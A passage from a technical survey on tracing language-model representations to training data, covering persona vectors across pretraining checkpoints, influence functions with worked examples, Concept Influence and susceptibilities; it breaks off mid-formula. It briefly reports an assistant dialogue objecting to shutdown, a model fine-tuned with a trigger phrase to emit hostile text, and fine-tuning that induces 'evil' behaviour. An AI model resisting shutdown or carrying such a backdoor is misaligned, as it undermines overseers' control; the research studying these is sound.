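If frequency affects linearity, researchers might be able to use linearity to learn about a corpus that only its developer can inspect. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, to estimate how often a term appeared in pretraining. One version used the model's accuracy on the question and the probability it gave to the correct answer. Another also used the faithfulness and causality measurements. They trained each version on one model and tested it on another, using the second model's corpus only to check the predictions. They adjusted only for the total number of tokens each model was trained on.

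The table gives the percentage of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count. The baseline always predicts the average frequency.

| Count to predict | Average frequency (baseline) | Probability and accuracy only | With linearity measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, GPT-J | 31% (± 15) | 42% (± 10) | 65% (± 12) |
| Objects, OLMo | 41% (± 17) | 41% (± 9) | 49% (± 12) |
| Co-occurrences, GPT-J | 57% (± 15) | 66% (± 9) | 76% (± 12) |
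| Co-occurrences, OLMo | 67% (± 16) | 60% (± 7) | 68% (± 8) |

The clearest success was predicting from OLMo how often objects appeared in GPT-J's corpus. Predictions from GPT-J to OLMo were only slightly better than the baseline. Co-occurrence counts were hard to predict in both models, even though co-occurrence had the strongest correlation with causality. The team points out that most of these counts lie close to the average, which makes the baseline hard to beat. Linearity may also be better at distinguishing common relations from rare ones than at distinguishing individual facts within a relation.

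The predictor's estimates for individual names can be far off. It estimated about 3.0 million occurrences of Australia in GPT-J's corpus, where the true count was 3.6 million, but about 975,000 for the constellation Boötes, which occurs 2,817 times. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times. The estimate for her was 5,826 using the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but only 131 using the same fact about Prince Harry. Both are estimates of the same count, so the difference must come from the measurement. The method might indicate whether a model trained on a lot of text about a subject, but its estimate for a single name is unreliable.

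### Following character traits through one training run

Researchers can count mentions of a fact in a corpus because they can list the words to search for. Character traits are harder to find in a corpus, so research on their origins has begun with checkpoints. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for such a trait, and researchers had previously extracted these vectors mainly from finished assistants.

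A model that has only been pretrained continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a fictional character called Alex as having either the trait or its opposite. They then began a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and let the model continue. Combining 20 situations with five pairs of descriptions gave 100 prompts for each trait. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence and for whether it showed the intended character. The team kept only those that scored above 50 on both.

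For each one, they averaged the residual stream at a chosen layer over the generated tokens. The persona vector v is the mean of these averages for text with the trait minus the mean for text with its opposite. To test v, they added it to the activations h while the model was writing:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction, and μ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer in the steered model. Activation lengths change considerably during pretraining, so adding a vector of fixed length would have a stronger effect at some checkpoints than at others. With this formula, c = 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the average activation at every checkpoint. The team used that value for three of the traits and 0.3 for humour. They then measured how much the trait score rose on 20 new situations that began without any description of Alex's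 character.

Working vectors first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. At 21 billion tokens, the team prompted the model with a sentence about a man named Alex dealing with business competitors. The unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could, while the model steered towards evil wrote that he would have to kill his competitors. Sycophancy and impoliteness were also fairly easy to steer by then. Humour was much harder to steer, and its effect remained weak even at the end of pretraining.

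The team tested whether any large steering vector would have had the same effect by steering with random directions and with vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels on the continuations. Both had little effect, while the real vectors raised trait scores three to ten times as much.

OLMo-3's pretraining was so long that 0.22% of it is 13 billion tokens, more than half of what Li and colleagues used to train each model in their 4chan experiment. The result is surprising mainly because the vectors remained useful for so much of the rest of the run.

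### How similar are the early and final vectors?

The earliest vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. Researchers can compare these vectors directly, unlike those of separately trained models, because the weights change gradually within one run. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine very close to zero, so 0.3 indicates a real relationship. But the vectors still point in quite different directions, about 73 degrees apart.

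Despite this, early vectors raised trait scores in both the final pretrained model and the post-trained assistant, although later vectors generally had stronger effects. If the trait depended only on the final direction, an early vector would be about 30% as effective as a final vector of the same length, at least when the steering is weak. The early vector's other components might also promote the trait. Researchers could test this by removing the early vector's component along the final one and steering with what remains.

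The change in direction doesn't necessarily mean that the model's representation of the trait changed as much. The team calculated each vector from text that the checkpoint itself generated, and this text also changed during training. Harming people for pleasure became more common in the evil continuations, and avoiding direct criticism became less common in the sycophantic ones. A vector calculated from different text could point in a different direction even if the model's weights were the same.

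The choice of prompts also affects the direction. At the end of OLMo-3's pretraining, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the evil vector separately from the descriptions of Alex, from short dialogues and from stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, yet each made the model more evil on average in all three types of text. So vectors for the same trait from the same checkpoint can differ almost as much as vectors from the beginning and end of pretraining. Replacing the model that scored the continuations made little difference, with cosines of at least 0.93 for each trait. The direction therefore seems to depend much more on the type of text than on the scoring model, though the team compared types of text only for evil.

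### Why extraction needs fluent text

A checkpoint can only yield a persona vector if it can generate coherent text that shows the trait. At the first checkpoints, too few continuations passed the filter because most were incoherent or didn't express the intended character. The vector first appears at 13 billion tokens, so the representation had formed by then at the latest. An earlier checkpoint might already have distinguished cruel characters from kind ones in its input, even though it couldn't yet generate convincing text about them.

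Prompt type probably also affects this date. At the end of pretraining, 72% of the continuations based on character descriptions passed the filter, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. With dialogues alone, the team would probably have found its first vectors later. Once extraction was possible, however, the share of continuations that passed wasn't closely related to steering strength.

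One solution would be to run every checkpoint on the same passages and calculate the vectors from those activations. Because the text would stay constant, researchers could separate a change in how the model encodes a passage from a change in what it tends to write. They could also take measurements at checkpoints that can't yet write well. However, the vectors might differ from those for text the model writes itself, and testing them by steering would still require fluent output.

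Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different corpus and training recipe. They found working vectors at its first released checkpoint, but Apertus had by then trained on 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of its total. That is about 16 times as many as OLMo-3 needed, so the replication can't confirm that the vectors form as early as they did in OLMo-3. It does support the finding that persona vectors appear early in a run and continue to change direction. Some results differed from those for OLMo-3. Apertus was easier to steer towards humour, and its evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained assistant.

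### Steering emotions at a much later stage

Another study found that steering began to work at a very different point in training. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, tried to steer checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a 7-billion-parameter model, towards six emotions. Steering towards anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, after which the effect increased sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust took longer and responded more weakly. When prompted, the model could express anger well before steering worked.

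Emotions may become steerable later than character traits, but differences in method could also affect the measured timing. She and colleagues first fine-tuned every checkpoint on a small set of conversations, so their measurements don't reflect pretraining alone. They then calculated the differences between activations for paired prompts and used the direction along which these differences varied most, which may differ from the average difference between an angry prompt and another one. Finally, they multiplied the vector by 40 at every checkpoint without adjusting for the length of the activations, so the steering could have been too weak at one checkpoint and disruptive at another.

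The scoring may also have favoured late checkpoints. The team asked ChatGPT to rate the outputs against steered text from CrystalChat, the assistant built from the final checkpoint, and counted that text as 10 out of 10. An early model that expressed anger in a different style might have scored low. Applying both teams' methods to the same checkpoints would show how much of the gap between 0.22% and 68% comes from differences in measurement.

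### Tracking features without choosing a trait in advance

Persona vectors and emotion vectors describe only the concepts that researchers decided to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find features without labels, but an SAE trained on one checkpoint doesn't share a dictionary with an SAE trained on the next, so researchers would have to decide which features match. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes how a crosscoder avoids this problem.

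A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that processes activations from several checkpoints at once. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights, but they all share one set of features f. To reconstruct the activations of checkpoint c, the crosscoder calculates

x̂_c = W_c f + b_c,

where each column of W_c is one feature's direction at that checkpoint. Training minimises the average reconstruction error across checkpoints, along with a penalty that encourages the crosscoder to use few features. If a feature's column is close to zero at an early checkpoint and long at a later one, the feature probably formed in between. Its direction can also rotate from one checkpoint to the next without the researchers losing track of it.

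Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders in this way in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* and found that most features began to form around a particular point in training, while more complex ones appeared later. The conference version of the paper relates this to a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase. The shared dictionary makes timings easier to compare across thousands of features, but researchers still need to check whether a crosscoder trained with another seed would find the same features.

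Other internal measurements change unevenly during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how activations spread across the available dimensions in OLMo and Pythia models. The training loss fell almost continuously, but the geometry of the representations went through distinct phases and sometimes reversed direction. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss these changes.

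### The date also depends on the instrument

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, compared two ways of estimating when a concept emerges during training, applying both to the same concepts and training runs. They studied 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of named entity, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For the first method, they trained linear probes and subtracted the score of a probe trained on random labels for each word, since a probe can do fairly well just by memorising words.

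They then measured whether the prediction loss was sensitive to the directions that the probes used. For each sampled token, they calculated the gradient g of the loss with respect to the activations. This is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase the loss fastest. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the concept's subspace, the share of the squared gradient that falls within it is

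π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖².

A random subspace with k of the d available dimensions would capture a share of k/d on average. The team therefore calculated log₂(π/(k/d)), where π is the share captured by a concept's subspace. This equals 1 when the subspace captures twice the share expected by chance. They then subtracted the same quantity for the random-label probe and called the result Concept Energy.

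The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the fastest improvement in probe performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and for nine in the one-billion-parameter model. For some concepts, Concept Energy rose again later in training. A concept can therefore have several plausible dates: the first peak in Concept Energy, the steepest rise in probe performance or the last major change. None of these shows when the concept starts to affect the model's behaviour. Concept Energy also doesn't directly measure what the models learned from a particular batch, because the team estimated the gradients on Wikipedia text, not on the batches used for training at each checkpoint.

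### What the date of a change leaves open

Even knowing exactly when a representation forms doesn't identify the data responsible. By 13 billion tokens, OLMo-3 had trained on many kinds of text. If the mix stays roughly constant, the amounts of fiction, forum posts and news all grow together, and any of them could have contributed to the evil vector. A sudden change in the mix would be more informative. But developers often make such a change at the start of midtraining, when the learning rate also begins to fall, so an internal change at that point could be due to the new mix or the falling learning rate.

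Combining checkpoints with corpus counts helps when there are many relations or traits to compare. Merullo and colleagues had enough relations to check whether those that became frequent sooner also became linear sooner. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits emerge earlier when they are common in the corpus and simple to express. This is plausible, but they studied only four traits, too few to separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity.

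The steering effect might also appear at a different point in training with another seed, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed only one pretraining run of each model. Their random-vector controls show that it depends on the vector's direction, but they don't show how much the timing of the effect would vary between runs. Trott found consistent timing across Pythia seeds, which gives some reason to expect the same here. But the attention heads in that study perform a simple operation that is useful in almost any text, and the timing of character traits could be less consistent.

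The early formation of a persona vector doesn't establish that early data matters most for the finished model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should intervene on personas during pretraining, especially in its earliest stages, but if a developer removed hostile text from the first 13 billion tokens, the model might form the same vector later from the rest of the corpus. Retraining experiments by Tice and colleagues and by Minder and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether such data has to come early. To test this directly for persona vectors, researchers could move hostile text from the beginning of pretraining to a later point, keep the total amount the same, and compare the final models across several seeds.

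## Can a representation be traced to particular training documents?

Checkpoints and corpus counts do not identify which documents are responsible for a representation. A researcher could find them directly by deleting one document, retraining the model and repeating the measurement, but this takes at least one training run per document. Training data attribution tries to estimate the result without retraining. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

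### Giving one example a little more weight

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N examples. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The optimum moves from θ* to a new point, θ(ε). The gradient of an objective is zero at its minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

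At θ* the gradient of J was zero, and close to θ* it grows in proportion to the distance moved: ∇J(θ) ≈ H(θ − θ*). Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Substituting this into the equation, and evaluating the gradient of L at θ* because the optimum has barely moved, gives

θ(ε) − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Let f be any quantity that depends smoothly on the weights. A small change in the weights changes f by the gradient of f times that change. For each unit of ε, f therefore changes by

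I(z) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

This is the influence of z on f. If it is positive, giving z more weight increases f. Adding a second copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

### A worked example with two weights

A simple example of a model is the line y = a + bx, fitted to four data points (x, y): (−3, 2), (−1, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 8). The loss on each point is half the squared error. The best fit is a = 4 and b = 1, which misses every point by 1. The line's prediction at x = 2, which we call f, is 6, and the gradient of f with respect to (a, b) is (1, 2).

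For this loss, H contains the averages of 1, x and x² over the data. The average of x is 0 and the average of x² is 5, so H is diagonal with entries 1 and 5. Its inverse is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.2.

At the point (3, 8), the line predicts 7, an error of −1. The gradient of the loss is the error times (1, x), or (−1, −3). Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives (−1, −0.6), so the influence is −(1 × (−1) + 2 × (−0.6)) = 2.2. Removing the point should change the prediction by about −2.2/4 = −0.55. The table compares such estimates with the result of refitting the line to the other three points. The last column leaves out H⁻¹ and multiplies the two gradients.

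| Point | Influence | Estimated change if removed | Actual change after refitting | Influence without H⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 2) | −0.2 | +0.05 | +0.17 | −5 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.6 | +0.15 | +0.21 | +1 |
| (1, 4) | −1.4 | +0.35 | +0.50 | −3 |
| (3, 8) | +2.2 | −0.55 | −1.83 | +7 |

The estimates have the right signs and rank the points correctly, but they are all too small, and for (3, 8) the true effect is more than three times the estimate. The formula assumes a tiny change in weight, but removing one point here removes a quarter of the data. If the dataset held 100 copies of each point, removing one copy of (3, 8) would change the prediction by an estimated −0.00550, close to the −0.00554 found by refitting. Removing a single document from a pretraining corpus is more like this smaller change. When a tenth of the corpus is removed at once, the sum of the documents' individual estimated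 influences can be far from the actual effect, because the change in weight is again large.

The last column shows why the inverse Hessian matters. Without it, (−1, 2) gets the wrong sign, and (−3, 2) looks like the second most influential point, although removing it makes the least difference. The rest of the data tightly constrains the slope, so H⁻¹ scales down a point's estimated effect on it.

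### What the formula means for a large model

A language model violates both assumptions behind the derivation. Developers stop pretraining before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore ask how the finished weights would move if one slightly lowered the loss on z while penalising changes to the weights and to the model's outputs on other data. The answer has the same form as before, with G + λI in place of H. G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, approximates H but never has negative curvature, so adding λI with λ > 0 guarantees that an inverse exists.

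This makes the formula meaningful for a model that hasn't converged, but the formula then describes a small adjustment to the finished model rather than a new training run. Grosse and colleagues expected it to miss some events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits and large rearrangements of a model's representations. These are what someone tracing a representation most wants to explain. The team tested how well their calculations match the effect of the small adjustment, but left open how well that effect captures what happens in training.

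The size of G is the other obstacle. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights has a G with a billion billion entries. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, uses three steps to make inverting G practical. It first treats the layers as independent, which gives each layer its own block of G. Within a layer, it then treats the incoming activations as independent of the gradients at the layer's output, which splits the block into two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion. Finally, EK-FAC keeps the main directions of curvature that these two matrices imply but remeasures the curvature along each one using real gradients. These steps only approximate G, and they don't bring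 the model any closer to convergence.

Even when the inverse takes little compute, the formula needs a gradient for every candidate document, and computing these for a whole corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues searched a fraction of the corpus. In some experiments they first narrowed it to the 10,000 sequences that overlapped most with the query in distinctive words. They also counted only the influence that passes through the MLP layers' weights, treating attention as fixed.

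Their f was the log-probability of a particular output. One query was a dialogue in which an assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the query. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. This suggests that the larger model generalises from text with a related theme, but it doesn't identify a representation, since many internal processes could raise the probability of the same words. EK-FAC treats layers separately, so the team could also divide each influence among the layers. This shows which layers' weights would change, but not what their activations would come to encode.

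### From outputs to internals

The derivation works for any f that depends smoothly on the weights, so f can also be an internal measurement. For an attention head, f might be the average attention the head gives to the preceding token. For a concept with direction v, it might be the projection v·a(x), where a(x) is the model's activation vector on a test text x. The rest of the formula stays the same, and it estimates how much each training document raised or lowered that measurement.

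Both definitions apply only to one model, because head numbers and directions may not carry over to a new training run. This doesn't matter for a tiny adjustment, but it is a problem when researchers retrain the model to check an attribution.

### Which documents help to form an induction head?

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced both types of head in the induction circuit: previous-token heads and the induction heads that read from them. For a previous-token head, f is its average attention to the preceding token in random sequences. For an induction head, they used repeated blocks of random tokens, and f is how much the head's output directly raises the score of the correct next token. The correct token is the one that followed the current token the last time it appeared.

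They computed the gradients and the EK-FAC approximation for the head's own weights only. This reduces the computation to about 12 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 384 for a 7-billion-parameter one, but it leaves out indirect effects. For example, a document that strengthens a previous-token head also helps any induction head that reads from that head, but the induction head's influence scores don't include this effect.

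The main experiments used four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. For each head, the team scored every training sequence from the period in which the head formed. For the induction head in the 14-million-parameter model, this period ran from about step 1,000 to 2,000 and covered 1,024,000 sequences. The method estimates the effect of small adjustments, and choosing this period made those estimates more relevant to circuit formation because a small adjustment matters more while the head is still forming. But a model at step 1,000 is far from convergence, so the scores need an independent check.

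The most influential sequences for the smallest model's induction head were extremely repetitive. They included LaTeX, program code, database rows, meaningless runs of the same few letters, and XML files in which long encoded strings recur with small variations. This fits the head's function of copying from earlier in the text, which is most useful when the text repeats itself. The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence, so influence was concentrated but not confined to a few documents.

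### What happened when the documents were removed or repeated

To test the scores, Chen and colleagues trained the models again through the same period with about a tenth of the sequences changed. They either discarded the gradients from the highest-scoring sequences or inserted extra copies of those sequences. They then tracked each head's characteristic attention pattern, a different measurement from the one they had used to score documents for induction heads. Removing the selected sequences delayed or weakened the head's development, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or adding the same number of random sequences had little effect. The result held for both types of head.

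A comparison with random documents cannot show whether influence scores do any better than a simple search for repetitive text. For induction heads, the team therefore also used control documents that matched the high-scoring ones on repeated two- and three-token sequences, entropy (how unpredictable the text is) and type of source. The high-scoring documents still had the largest effect, which is good evidence that the scores capture more than obvious repetition. However, the runs kept Pythia's original seed and data order, so it is unclear how much the size of the effect would vary between seeds.

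The documents mostly changed how fast the heads developed. With or without them, the heads eventually reached similar scores. In a more extreme test, the team ignored the gradients from 95% of the sequences during part of the formation period, and the induction score still rose. Because the circuit formed without the removed samples, they seem helpful to its development, although Chen and colleagues call them necessary. The documents have a clear effect on the head's score at step 1,500, but their effect on its score at the end of training may be close to zero.

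The timing of the influential sequences is also evidence against a decisive set of documents. The head's score rises abruptly, but influential sequences occur at an even rate throughout the period. The team took influential sequences from 100-step intervals early, in the middle and late in the period, and used each set to replace the influential sequences at steps 1,400 to 1,500. All three sets worked better than random replacements. It seems that the model needs to accumulate enough text of a certain kind, and that thousands of documents can supply it.

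To test whether new text of the same kind would be enough, the team had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 top sequences and write programs to generate text with those patterns. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16% at the end of the test period. The patterns came from the 14-million-parameter model, but they also raised the 160-million-parameter model's score from 0.508 to 0.558. Patterns from the larger model raised it only to 0.521. The difference between those two gains could be due to chance, but the gain from the smaller model's patterns fits other evidence that induction heads depend on a structure many documents share.

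The same interventions also changed how well the models used long contexts. Chen and colleagues measured how much lower the prediction loss was at token 500 of a passage than over the first 50 tokens. This gap grew when induction heads developed faster and shrank when they developed more slowly. They present this as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible. Training on repetitive documents could also improve long-context use through other mechanisms, so changing the data can't by itself show that the heads were responsible.

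For larger models the evidence is descriptive, because retraining them was too expensive. The team traced induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, where the top sequences repeated less literally: alphabetical word lists, tables of months and values, and search phrases built on one template. They also traced a few sparse autoencoder features in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The top documents for one feature were full of mathematical notation, and those for another were full of line breaks. These matches are plausible but haven't been tested by changing the training data.

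### Tracing a concept's direction

A head's function is easy to define with synthetic sequences, but for a concept such as cruelty, researchers have to use a direction in the model's activations. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) sets f to the projection of the activations onto such a direction, which can be a probe, a persona vector or a sparse autoencoder feature. The main reason was that ordinary influence functions, which start from the wording of one output, often return documents that share its wording but not its meaning.

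They tested this on fine-tuning, not pretraining. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned finished Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained dangerous medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or wrong answers to maths problems. Fine-tuning on such material can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They ranked the training examples by their influence on an "evil" persona vector, removed the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned again and had another language model rate the results.

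Removing the examples selected by Concept Influence lowered the evil rating more than removing those selected by ordinary influence functions, on all four datasets. Training only on the highest-ranked examples raised it. Fine-tuning on the whole insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, while fine-tuning on the selected subset gave a score roughly ten times higher. For most datasets, the correlation between the two methods' scores was only about 0.4, so changing f from an output to a direction selects rather different examples.

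Concept Influence is no faster than ordinary influence functions, though. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence and 1,161 seconds with ordinary influence functions, in both cases after the computationally intensive step of approximating the inverse Hessian. Kowal and colleagues derive two faster methods from the formula by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and simplifying further. One compares the activations for a training response with those for the model's own response to the same prompt, and took 142 seconds. The other projects the training example's activations onto the direction, and took 57 seconds. Both often came close to the full method, but the faster one sometimes failed completely on the maths dataset, where the training examples look nothing like the conversations used to test for evil. The two-weight example shows one way this can happen,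 since leaving out H⁻¹ reversed a point's sign.

The results were less clear on a real dataset of conversations between people and an assistant. Fine-tuning an older Qwen model on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. The fastest method gave the best result. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples it rated safest still raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the evil score to only 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error, and did better on subsets larger than 10% of the data.

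These experiments provide less evidence about the origin of a representation than the method's name implies. The team judged success by the retrained models' behaviour, so we don't know how much the removed examples had changed the projection onto the evil direction. The direction also existed before fine-tuning began, so fine-tuning could have made the model use it more often without changing what it represents. A study of pretraining would have to explain how the direction formed, and an early checkpoint might have no usable v to put into the formula.

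A small experiment in the same study comes closer, because the features it examined did appear during the training being traced. The team fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger phrase appeared, then used crosscoders to find features that were new after this training. Ranking the training examples by their influence on these features separated those with the trigger from the rest with an average precision of about 0.95 out of 1. But a behavior tied to one fixed phrase has a much clearer source than a concept learned from billions of tokens of ordinary text.

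### Shifting the data mix slightly

Since many documents can substitute for one another, it may make more sense to ask about a type of text. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a quantity called a susceptibility, which describes how a component would change if the training mix contained, for example, slightly more legal text or code.

Let q be the original data and q′ the data to be added, and let the new mix be (1 − h)q + hq′. The method considers all the weights close to the trained ones, giving more probability to those with a lower loss. If φ is some measurement of a component, it has an average over these nearby weights, and this average shifts as h rises from zero. The susceptibility χ is the rate of that shift, divided by a constant that sets how strongly the method favours low loss. It can be computed without changing the data at all, because

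χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where L′ is the loss on the added type of text and L is the loss on the original mix.

Adding legal text makes weights that predict legal text well more probable, so if φ tends to be high for those weights, its average will rise. To estimate the covariance, the researchers start at the trained weights and take many small training steps with random noise added. A penalty keeps the weights from drifting far. At each step they record φ and the two losses, then calculate how these measurements vary together.

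This is closely related to an influence function. If the loss is shaped like a bowl near the trained weights, the sampled weights spread out in proportion to H⁻¹, so in the line-fitting example the intercept would have five times the variance of the slope. For small variations, the covariance then gives the same answer as the influence formula. Sampling avoids inverting a Hessian, but the samples have to represent the nearby weights well. Baker and colleagues consider this requirement the method's main limitation and note that the effect of the sampler's settings is still poorly understood.

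To measure their φ, they vary the weights of a single head, keep the rest of the model fixed and record how much the overall loss increases, so φ also differs from an attention score. A susceptibility therefore describes how sensitive the model's performance is to that head's weights, and how this sensitivity would change with the data. Once the researchers subtract the head's average, a negative value for an individual token suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that the head suppresses it.

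The team applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 attention heads. They measured each head's response to tokens from datasets such as code, patents, legal opinions and emails, then looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The largest pattern, which explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, was nearly the same for all heads and reflected where words begin and end. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. Earlier experiments had identified that circuit by switching heads off. The same separation appeared in four models trained with different seeds, so it is unlikely to be noise.

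A follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), calculated 780,000 sets of susceptibilities in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model and grouped them into clusters. Some clusters correspond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, others to mathematical notation or code. The approach can also run on larger models. Baker and colleagues estimate that analysing all 384 attention heads in one checkpoint of a 1.4-billion-parameter model costs about $5,000.

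Baker and colleagues support susceptibilities by showing that the results agree with what was already known about a circuit, whereas Chen and colleagues tested influence on induction heads by changing the training data and observing the circuit's response. A susceptibility also describes how a trained model would react to a small change in the data mix, so a head could react strongly to more code even if it first formed on ordinary prose. Adding a small amount of code to a real training run and measuring the same heads would show how far the prediction holds.

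### What if another seed puts the function in a different head?

The claim that certain XML files strengthened head 3 in layer 3 of a Pythia model may be true of only one training run, because induction may develop in a different head with another random seed. To be useful as a claim about the corpus, it has to refer to a function, such as induction, that researchers can find in any run.

Results from the smallest Pythia model give some support for this broader reading. Its three strongest induction heads shared many of their most influential documents with one another, but far fewer with heads that did other things. When Chen and colleagues removed or repeated the documents selected for one induction head, the other induction heads also changed. So even within a single run, the documents seem to act on induction in general more than on the head used to find them.

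In the model with 160 million parameters, the induction function moved between heads. After an intervention, some heads weakened while others strengthened, and one lost 0.26 of its induction score and stopped acting as an induction head. A researcher who had measured only that head would have concluded that the change in the data had damaged the circuit, when it might only have shifted induction to other heads. The total induction score over all heads, or the highest score of any head, would be a safer choice of f, since either can be compared across runs without matching head numbers.

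After retraining, researchers also have to extract the direction v again from the new model, using the same texts and procedure. They then have to compare how accurately the old and new directions separate cruel from kind characters, each in its own model.

Even with the unit redefined, the influence scores still depend on the random seed. Each score is a derivative calculated at one set of weights, while a document's counterfactual effect is an average over many possible runs. Chen and colleagues report that their top-ranked documents remained much the same under different seeds, but they present this as a check on incidental randomness in their procedure. A more demanding test would be to pretrain several models independently, find the induction heads in each, and compare the documents that the method selects. The ranking of individual XML files might well change from run to run, even if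 repetitive markup always ranked near the top.

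## Do such attributions hold when the data is removed and the model retrained?

An attribution score is a prediction about a training run that hasn't been done, so the direct way to check it is to do the run. Researchers remove the highest-scoring training examples, retrain with the same recipe and repeat the measurement. For comparison, they also train a model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because losing any data can change a model a little. If both removals have the same effect, the scores were no use for that measurement. Chen and colleagues' attributions for induction heads held up in a test like this, but most such tests concern fine-tuning data and the finished model's behaviour.

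### Testing all the scores at once

Removing the top examples tests only one end of a ranking. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, defined the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test the whole of it. They draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size, train a model on each and record some output f. The attribution method's prediction for a subset S is the sum of the scores τ of the examples in it:

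g(S) = Σ τᵢ, summed over the examples i in S.

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between g and f across the subsets. It compares only how g and f rank the subsets, so it is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In the line-fitting example from the previous section, the four points at x = −3, −1, 1 and 3 had influences of −0.2, −0.6, −1.4 and +2.2 on the line's prediction at x = 2. Keeping two points at a time gives six subsets, which is few enough to work through.

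| Points kept (x) | Sum of influences | Rank | Prediction after refitting | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | −2.0 | 1 | 5.0 | 3 |
| −3 and 1 | −1.6 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 |
| −3 and −1 | −0.8 | 3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.8 | 4 | 6.0 | 4 |
| −1 and 3 | 1.6 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| −3 and 3 | 2.0 | 6 | 7.0 | 6 |

If m is the number of subsets and d is the rank difference for each, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)). Here m is 6 and two subsets are off by two ranks each, so the LDS is 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77.

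The LDS depends on how much data the subsets leave out. If we drop only one point at a time, the influences rank the four outcomes perfectly and get an LDS of 1.0, while the cruder scores that omit the inverse Hessian get 0.4. On the half-size subsets in the table, both get 0.77. So we can't use an LDS computed on halves of a dataset to judge how well a method predicts the effect of removing a few documents.

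Park and colleagues estimate that computing a linear datamodeling score (LDS) requires retraining 100 to 500 models. Training that many is practical for small image classifiers and for fine-tuning BERT, but a hundred pretraining runs of the size Tice and colleagues used would take about two million GPU-hours.

### Why a perfect method can score badly

Refitting a line to the same points always gives the same answer, but retraining a neural network doesn't. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write the output of a model trained on subset S with seed ξ as

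f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ),

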